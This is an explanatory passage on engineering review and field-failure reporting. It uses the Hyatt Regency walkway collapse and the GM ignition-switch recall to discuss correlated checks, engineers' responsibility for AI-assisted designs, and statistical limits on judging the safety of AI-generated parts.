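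The people working on the walkways may have come closer. According to the architect's log for 30 October 1979, fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the atrium's connections. The entry gives no details of the comment, which may have had nothing to do with the rods. But a refusal to work on one walkway was a good reason to have an engineer calculate whether it was safe. The hotel opened nine months later with the same connections.

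### Why several checks can work like one

Companies often add a second or third review, expecting each to catch most of what the others miss. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 designs have a serious fault and that three checks each catch 70% of these faults. If the misses are independent, about 1.4 faulty designs go undetected (50 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If every check misses the same faults, 15 go undetected, as many as with a single check.

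Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10 of the 50 faults are of a kind that none of the checks covers. Each check still catches 35 faults, all from the other 40, which is 87.5% of those 40. If the checks miss faults among those 40 independently of one another, all three together miss an average of 0.08 of them, plus all 10 of the others.

| Checks | Misses independent | 10 faults invisible to all | Same faults missed every time |
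|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Two | 4.5 | 10.6 | 15 |
| Three | 1.4 | 10.1 | 15 |
| Four | 0.4 | 10.0 | 15 |

In the middle column, a fourth check of the same kind adds almost nothing. A fourth check that found only half of the invisible faults, and no others, would look poor on its own because it would catch 5 faults out of 50, but it would halve the number that escape.

A company could not discover this problem from its own records. Two of these checks would each find 35 faults, and about 31 of those would be the same. The usual way to estimate the total from two overlapping lists is to multiply their lengths and divide by the number of faults on both, which gives 35 × 35 ÷ 31, or about 40. The estimate leaves out the ten faults that neither check can detect. To find out about those, the company has to plant known faults in some designs or test finished parts until they break.

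The detailer, the technician, Duncan, Gillum, the contractor and the architect all handled or approved the Hyatt shop drawings, but none of them worked out the load on the connection, and several assumed that somebody else had. The two who asked about the change both asked Duncan, so both relied on his mistaken answer. If each of the six had had an independent 70% chance of catching the fault, all of them would have missed it about once in 1,400 times. The city's building department had also approved the original plans, and the notes that survive from its review are about fire protection.

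An independent check needs a separate source of information as well as a separate signature. A reviewer could calculate the loads from the requirements without seeing the first engineer's figures. The company could also require engineers to attach their calculation to the approval form. At G.C.E., this rule would have exposed the gap at once, because nobody had a calculation to attach.

Similarly, if three reviewers of an AI-generated design each ask the design software whether a joint is strong enough, all three are relying on the same assessment.

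### Who answers for an AI-assisted design

Professional bodies have so far applied the Hyatt principle to AI, holding licensed engineers responsible for work they did not prepare themselves. ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, also keeps the licensed engineer responsible however a project uses AI, and calls for rigorous verification of the AI's output.

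The most detailed ruling concerns an invented case. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considers an engineer who drafted plans for groundwater equipment with AI software they had never used before, gave the plans a cursory review and sealed them. The client then noticed misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required. The board decided that using the software was acceptable but that sealing the plans after so little checking was unethical. It said that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's. The board found no general duty to tell the client about the AI but recommended considering disclosure.

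In this example, the client found the fault downstream, when reading the plans. The board did not treat that as a substitute for the engineer's own work. US licensing rules require an engineer to be in "responsible charge" of anything they seal, which NSPE defines as active involvement from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings only after someone else has prepared them does not qualify. Under this definition, a machinist's or manufacturing engineer's review can add to the responsible engineer's oversight but can't replace it. An engineer who only approves what the software produces doesn't meet the standard either.

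*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) describes the engineer's duties in the most detail. The engineer should verify the AI system's input data, supervise the work in progress as well as the result, and keep records of inputs, outputs and calculations. The engineer must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

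Requiring an engineer to reproduce the design would have helped at the Hyatt, because anyone who tried would have found no calculation for the connection. This requirement is harder to apply to generative design. An engineer can calculate the stress in a bone-shaped bracket with separate software, but probably couldn't arrive at the same shape by hand. For such parts, it seems more sensible to require the engineer to reproduce the evidence that the part is strong enough.

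None of this guidance limits how many designs one engineer may approve. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* observes that the court faulted Gillum mainly for his failings as a manager. He was legally responsible for all those projects from the start, but that did not give him time to check them. Fear of losing a licence may make engineers more careful and less prone to automation bias, but a firm that wants designs checked properly also has to limit how many each engineer seals.

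The rules also leave out many of the people who design manufactured products. The Missouri law that exempted Havens's staff applied to manufacturers' employees doing engineering on their own firm's products, and many other US states have similar exemptions. A company that designs its own brackets or circuit boards with AI may therefore have no licensed engineer responsible for them. NSPE wants the people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If that became law, a developer whose software doubled the load on a connection without flagging the change might be held responsible along with the engineer who approved the drawing.

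## The General Motors ignition switch and the limits of field-failure reports

A General Motors (GM) engineer approved an ignition switch that the supplier had already measured and found too weak, whereas the engineers at the Hyatt approved a connection that nobody had calculated. Drivers began reporting problems with the switch within a year of the first cars, and the reports continued for more than a decade before GM announced a recall in February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

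Field-failure reports come from people who already own the product, so they arrive after every earlier check has missed the fault. They are also the main evidence of how a design behaves over years of ordinary use.

### A key that turned too easily

The switch had a Run position for driving and an Accessory position, which leaves some electrical equipment on while the engine is off. A spring-loaded plunger dropped into a notch to hold the key in place. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014), turning the key from Run to Accessory was supposed to take 20 ± 5 newton-centimetres (N-cm) of torque, or twisting force. A 200 g weight hanging from a 10 cm lever produces about 20 N-cm.

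Fortune (2014) reports that every set of switch samples the supplier, Delphi, tested in January 2002 fell below the torque specification. A month later, a Delphi engineer told GM that the torque was as low as 9.5 N-cm, and warned that fixing it could crack parts of the switch, wear it out early and harm its electrical performance. Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible, replied that he didn't want to compromise the electrical performance. He let the switch, which he called "the switch from hell", go into production. GM put it in the Saturn Ion in late 2002 and later in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars.

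GM eventually calculated, in internal slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), that a switch that took 10 N-cm of torque to turn would do so under a hanging weight of 0.8 to 0.9 kg, depending on the position of the steering column. Few people carry keys that heavy, but when GM drove a test car into a deep pothole at 25 mph, the interior briefly experienced 13 times gravity, at which a 92 g bunch of keys pulls as hard as 1.2 kg. A switch that met the specification's minimum of 15 N-cm could just have held against that pull. A driver's knee could also turn the switch by knocking the keys.

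Turning the key out of Run stopped the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and switched off the module that fires the airbags. In a typical case, the car left the road and hit something small, the key turned, and the airbags were already off when the car hit a tree.

### Twelve years from failed test to recall

The dates below come mainly from GM's slides, CTV News and a 2015 audit of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published the audit as *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle*.

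| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | Delphi's samples fail the torque test | – |
| February 2002 | DeGiorgio approves the switch | 1 month |
| September 2003 | A driver tells NHTSA that a knee against the keys shut off the engine | 19 months |
| February 2005 | GM warns dealers, but not owners | 17 months |
| July 2005 | A 16-year-old dies in a Cobalt, the first death linked to the switch | 5 months |
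| April 2006 | DeGiorgio approves a stronger switch under the same part number | 9 months |
| February 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper connects the switch with the airbags | 10 months |
| August 2011 | GM assigns an investigator to the airbag failures | 54 months |
| Spring 2012 | GM staff know that the switch can disable the airbags | About 8 months |
| Spring 2013 | An outside engineer shows that the switch has changed | About 12 months |
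| February 2014 | GM notifies NHTSA and begins the recall | About 10 months |
| December 2015 | The compensation fund publishes its final count | 22 months |

A manufacturer has five working days to tell NHTSA about a safety defect. GM took about 20 months to report the ignition switch defect, and some of its staff deliberately kept the investigation outside the normal recall process, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors And Deferred Prosecution*). GM paid a $35 million penalty under its 2014 consent order with NHTSA and later forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal case. The recall started with about 700,000 cars and grew to roughly 2.6 million worldwide.

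### Why GM treated a stall as an inconvenience

GM's engineers knew about the stalls early. The Cobalt's quality manager experienced one, but he and his colleagues classed the stalls as a convenience problem. They assumed that a driver could still steer and brake with more effort, then restart the engine. Valukas (2014), a lawyer whom GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, testified in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail.

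The classification determined how much GM was willing to spend. It is reasonable to ask whether fixing a merely annoying fault is worth the money, and GM's committees spent months on that question. They rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. It would have replaced the long slot for the key ring with a small hole, giving hanging keys less leverage. Shortly before the recall, GM estimated that fitting key inserts to 778,563 cars, and new switches to those built before November 2006, would cost $41.3 million, or about $53 a car.

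GM took no action on an internal problem report from October 2004 about the low effort needed to turn the key, and closed it under a code meaning that the part had met its requirements. Delphi's tests had shown otherwise almost three years earlier. But according to Valukas, the people investigating the Cobalt didn't learn until 2013 that DeGiorgio had approved a switch below its specification.

The February 2005 notice to dealers described the danger of a stall. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) recounts that the notice told dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key rings. A later service bulletin, which GM filed under "Steering" and NHTSA added to its database in 2007, mentioned a loss of electrical systems but not a stall.

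### Two switches with one part number

The switch that DeGiorgio approved in April 2006 had a longer plunger and a different spring, which made the key harder to turn. Because the part number stayed the same, GM's records did not distinguish the new switch from the old one. GM's slides give the results by model year.

| Model year | US cars | All reports of possible key movement | Per 100,000 cars per year | Airbag failures among them | Per 100,000 cars per year |
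|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 140,646 | 248 | 19.6 | 11 | 0.89 |
| 2006 | 229,231 | 134 | 7.4 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 2007 | 248,137 | 22 | 1.3 | 5 | 0.29 |

The new switch probably reached the factory in late 2006, so it doesn't explain the fall between the 2005 and 2006 cars. GM had no explanation for that. From 2008 onwards, GM counted no airbag failures of this kind. In 2009, a GM safety engineer asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed, and he said that nothing relevant had. He later testified that he didn't remember authorising the change, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). According to Fortune, the unchanged part number caused a seven-year delay.

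GM measured the torque in 44 scrapped cars in May 2012 but did not find the cause. Mark Hood, an engineer working for a dead driver's family, found it after he collected switches from wrecked Cobalts, measured them, X-rayed them and took them apart. He told NSPE it was then "pretty obvious" that the plunger had changed. Exhibits from McSwain Engineering (2014) give its height as 3.68 mm in a 2005 switch, 3.95 mm in a car built in August 2006 and 4.77 mm in one built in March 2007. The 2005 switch turned at 9.24 N-cm, compared with 17.57 N-cm for a new replacement part.

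The shared part number also made the recall larger. General Motors warned in a recall bulletin that repairers might have fitted the old switch to cars from 2008 to 2011, so it had to recall those too. The redesigned switch was stronger than the old one but still turned fairly easily. According to Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*, Delphi found that most of the redesigned switches turned at 15 N-cm of torque or less.

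### How a driver's complaint reaches the regulator

A driver whose car stalls usually takes it to a dealer. If the dealer repairs it under warranty, the manufacturer receives a claim and assigns it to a category. Under the TREAD Act, a US law passed in 2000, manufacturers send NHTSA early-warning data every quarter, mostly counts of warranty claims, complaints and property damage for each category. At a US House hearing in April 2014, NHTSA's acting head explained that the agency learns how many warranty repairs there were and which part they involved, but not why the customer complained.

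NHTSA receives more detail about two kinds of cases. Manufacturers send it every claim that a defect caused a death or injury, and individual field reports from sources other than dealers, such as their own employees. Drivers can also complain to NHTSA directly.

The categories are broad, with 24 covering a vehicle that may have over 15,000 components. In 2005, a GM employee reported that a knee had knocked the key holder and stalled a Cobalt, and GM filed the report under "Engine and Engine Cooling". Two years later, GM filed an almost identical report about a Pontiac under "Electrical". NHTSA's contractors also made mistakes, filing the September 2003 complaint about the Saturn partly under headlight switches. Anyone counting reports in a single category would have found only some of these reports.

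Drivers were often right about the cause. After three stalls, one Cobalt owner wrote to GM in June 2005, with a copy to NHTSA, calling the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." The dealer's service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting the keychain with his knee.

### The trooper who put it together

NHTSA had evidence of two problems, stalls and airbag failures, and treated them separately.

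In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper who examined a fatal Cobalt crash connected the ignition switch to the airbags' failure to open. The trooper noted that the ignition had been in Accessory when the car hit the trees, then searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt switches turning off while the car was being driven. The trooper concluded in the report that the key had probably turned because so little effort was needed to turn it, keeping the airbags from opening.

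GM sent the report to NHTSA but coded the crash as involving none of the listed components. Two NHTSA employees read the file in 2007, and neither recorded the trooper's explanation. The agency's own crash investigators suggested the same cause that April, but its defects office says its staff did not review their report. In November, a panel decided not to open an investigation. Its members believed that the airbags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. A senior official still wanted staff to follow the issue closely, but the employee assigned to it left in 2008 and nobody took over. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that NHTSA had ample information by 2007.

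Workload made such mistakes more likely. In 2014, NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints, or about 330 each working day. One employee screened each day's complaints in about half the day, spending about 44 seconds on each, and passed about a tenth of them to eight specialists. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General thought 13 airbag reports from 2012 and 2013 might involve the switch, but NHTSA staff had read only one of them before the recall. GM had begun sending files in .docx format, which NHTSA's software couldn't read.

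The auditors also criticised NHTSA for not working out what its statistics would look like if there were no defects. Suppose similar cars average two airbag complaints a quarter and one model has five. Chance alone would produce five or more about 5% of the time, so among 300 models with no defect, about 16 would reach five in any quarter. Without this baseline, an analyst can't tell whether five complaints deserve attention.

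NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. In a follow-up, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out.

### Medical devices, and the reports nobody files

US rules for medical devices put more weight on individual cases. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. A car maker, by contrast, could report a stall only as part of a quarterly count if it classed the stall as a convenience problem.

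Most devices also carry a unique identifier, and a manufacturer must assign a new one when a change creates a new version or model. Such a rule would have made it harder to conceal a longer plunger by keeping the old part number, although the manufacturer still has to recognise that the change creates a new version.

Even so, many failures go unreported. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so the figure is a poor guide to current reporting rates. But a nurse who replaces a faulty pump and carries on still has little reason to report the fault.

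Car makers have also left out reports. One admitted in 2014 to omitting about 1,700 death and injury claims, and a maker of recreational vehicles failed to send required data for about ten years. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". The agency had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it for this purpose. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, criticised Valukas for not examining GM's own early-warning reports, which it said showed deaths and injuries from the switch as early as 2004.

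GM originally counted 13 deaths and the fund counted 124, a gap that Fortune (2015) describes as nearly tenfold. GM's count was almost certainly too low, but the gap is not a reliable measure of under-reporting, because the fund's total is not an engineering estimate of how many people the switch killed. The Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015) reports that the fund accepted 399 of 4,343 claims, including 275 for injuries. The fund made no technical evaluations so that it could pay people quickly, and according to Autoblog (2015), 61% of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as a driver not wearing a seatbelt.

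### What a clean record proves

A company that has received no failure reports may want to conclude that its design is safe. How far it can do so depends on the number of units. If each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n units fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

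p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

The last column below assumes that owners report only one failure in ten, which makes the limit ten times as high.

| Units with no reported failure | Limit if owners report every failure | Limit if owners report one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | None |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the company has 20 units in the field and only one failure in ten is reported, a lack of reports doesn't rule out any failure rate. Even if all 20 units failed, there would be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the failures would be reported.

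The calculation also covers only the time the units have been in use. GM's slides put the Cobalt's airbag failures at 0.47 per 100,000 cars per year. Showing a lower rate would have taken about 640,000 car-years without a failure. GM employees test-drove 80 to 90 Cobalts before the launch, and a fleet of 90 would have had about a 0.04% chance of having such a failure in a year.

Less serious events give much earlier warning. Only 23 of the 404 reports in GM's table are airbag failures. The rest are stalls, loose keys and related repairs, about 17 for each airbag failure. At least one person driving a test car had a stall. A company that waits to count injuries ignores most of its evidence, but it can use the milder reports only if someone works out what else happens when the engine stops.

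### Many designs from one model

AI-generated parts can make the numbers even smaller. If a company orders a different bracket for every machine it builds, there may be only one unit of each design. One bracket that hasn't failed rules out only failure rates above 95%.

The brackets may still share a cause of failure. Suppose one version of a design model draws bolt holes too close to the edge in 2% of its brackets, and 20 customers each order 50 different brackets. Each customer gets about one bad bracket and may blame an unlucky prompt. Someone who saw all 1,000 designs would find about 20 with the same fault. The developer is best placed to collect reports of these faults, but its customers may not want to share their drawings, and it has commercial reasons not to search thoroughly.

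If all 1,000 brackets survived and every owner would have reported a failure, the pooled limit would be 0.3%. This limit applies to the average across all the brackets that the same version might design. The next 1,000 could still include 997 perfect brackets and three that are certain to break, so the clean record isn't enough to approve any particular new bracket for use in an aircraft.

Pooling by version also requires each version name to refer to only one model. A company may keep the model version in its design records, but if the developer updates the model without changing its name, those records have the same flaw as GM's part number.

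### When to pool reports

GM's cars illustrate both mistakes. The Ion and the Chevrolet HHR used the same switch as the Cobalt. GM had 23 reports of airbag failures from 618,014 Cobalts and their Pontiac twins, two unconfirmed reports from 478,986 Ions, and none from 214,072 HHRs. Pooling all three groups would have made the Cobalt's problem look smaller, at 1.9 reports per 100,000 cars instead of 3.7.

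Separating the car models was also misleading. GM left the Ion and HHR out of the first recall and added them two and a half weeks later. The HHR had more room for the driver's knee, which may have made the fault rarer, but its switch was just as weak. The Ion didn't record crash data when the key was in Accessory, so some of its failures may have left no evidence. GM needed to pool data from all the models to judge the switch, but it also needed to look at each model separately to estimate the danger to its drivers.

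The same approach suits AI-generated parts. An engineer should pool reports about the feature the model gets wrong across parts that have it and do a similar job. Suppose a model version has trouble only with threaded holes. Of its 10,000 parts, 200 have threaded holes and 30 of those fail, while 20 of the other 9,800 fail for unrelated reasons. Parts with threaded holes fail at a rate of 15%, but the overall failure rate is 0.5%, which might not worry anyone.

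Comparing versions is risky if engineers give them different work. In this invented example, the newer version is better at both kinds of bracket but looks more than twice as bad overall, because it gets more of the difficult ones.

| Model version | Simple brackets that failed | Complex brackets that failed | All brackets that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
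| Newer | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) |

Ten thousand identical brackets provide good evidence about that bracket but are only one example of the model's work. For n parts with m copies of each design, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent parts as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ ranges from 0, if copies fail independently, to 1, if they all fail or survive together. With 100 designs, 100 copies of each and ρ at 0.5, the 10,000 parts are equivalent to about 198 independent ones. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.5%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent parts would support.

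Some designs differ too much for engineers to pool their failure data. The same model may design a bracket that holds a cable indoors and one that carries a motor outdoors, but a year without failures in the first is almost no evidence about fatigue in the second. Engineers can still treat a failure in one as a reason to inspect the other, even if the two failure rates are unrelated.

### Faults that only owners can find

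GM's ignition switch is an imperfect example of why field reports are needed, because Delphi had found the low torque before anyone bought a car. A reviewer who compared the test results with the specification could have stopped the switch from being used. But the test results didn't show how drivers sat, how much they hung on their key rings, or how often a car would hit a kerb before a crash. Machinists and manufacturing engineers didn't have that information either. Nor would they know about a load that nobody entered in an optimiser, or that a device would overheat because its owner keeps it on a sunny windowsill.

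Owners can report such faults only if the form lets them describe what happened. NHTSA's website asked drivers to choose from 18 categories of parts, and the agency's screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong ones. The site didn't accept photographs or police reports, whereas the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's site accepted up to 25 files with each complaint.

A failed part is often better evidence than a complaint about it. Hood solved a problem that had puzzled GM for years by buying old switches from salvage yards and opening them. A company that sells AI-generated parts could offer to pay for the return of broken ones, along with a few that had not failed, and compare each with its CAD model. Although a statistician could infer almost nothing from the single failure of a one-off bracket, a crack that starts at a badly placed hole can be enough to identify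 the fault.
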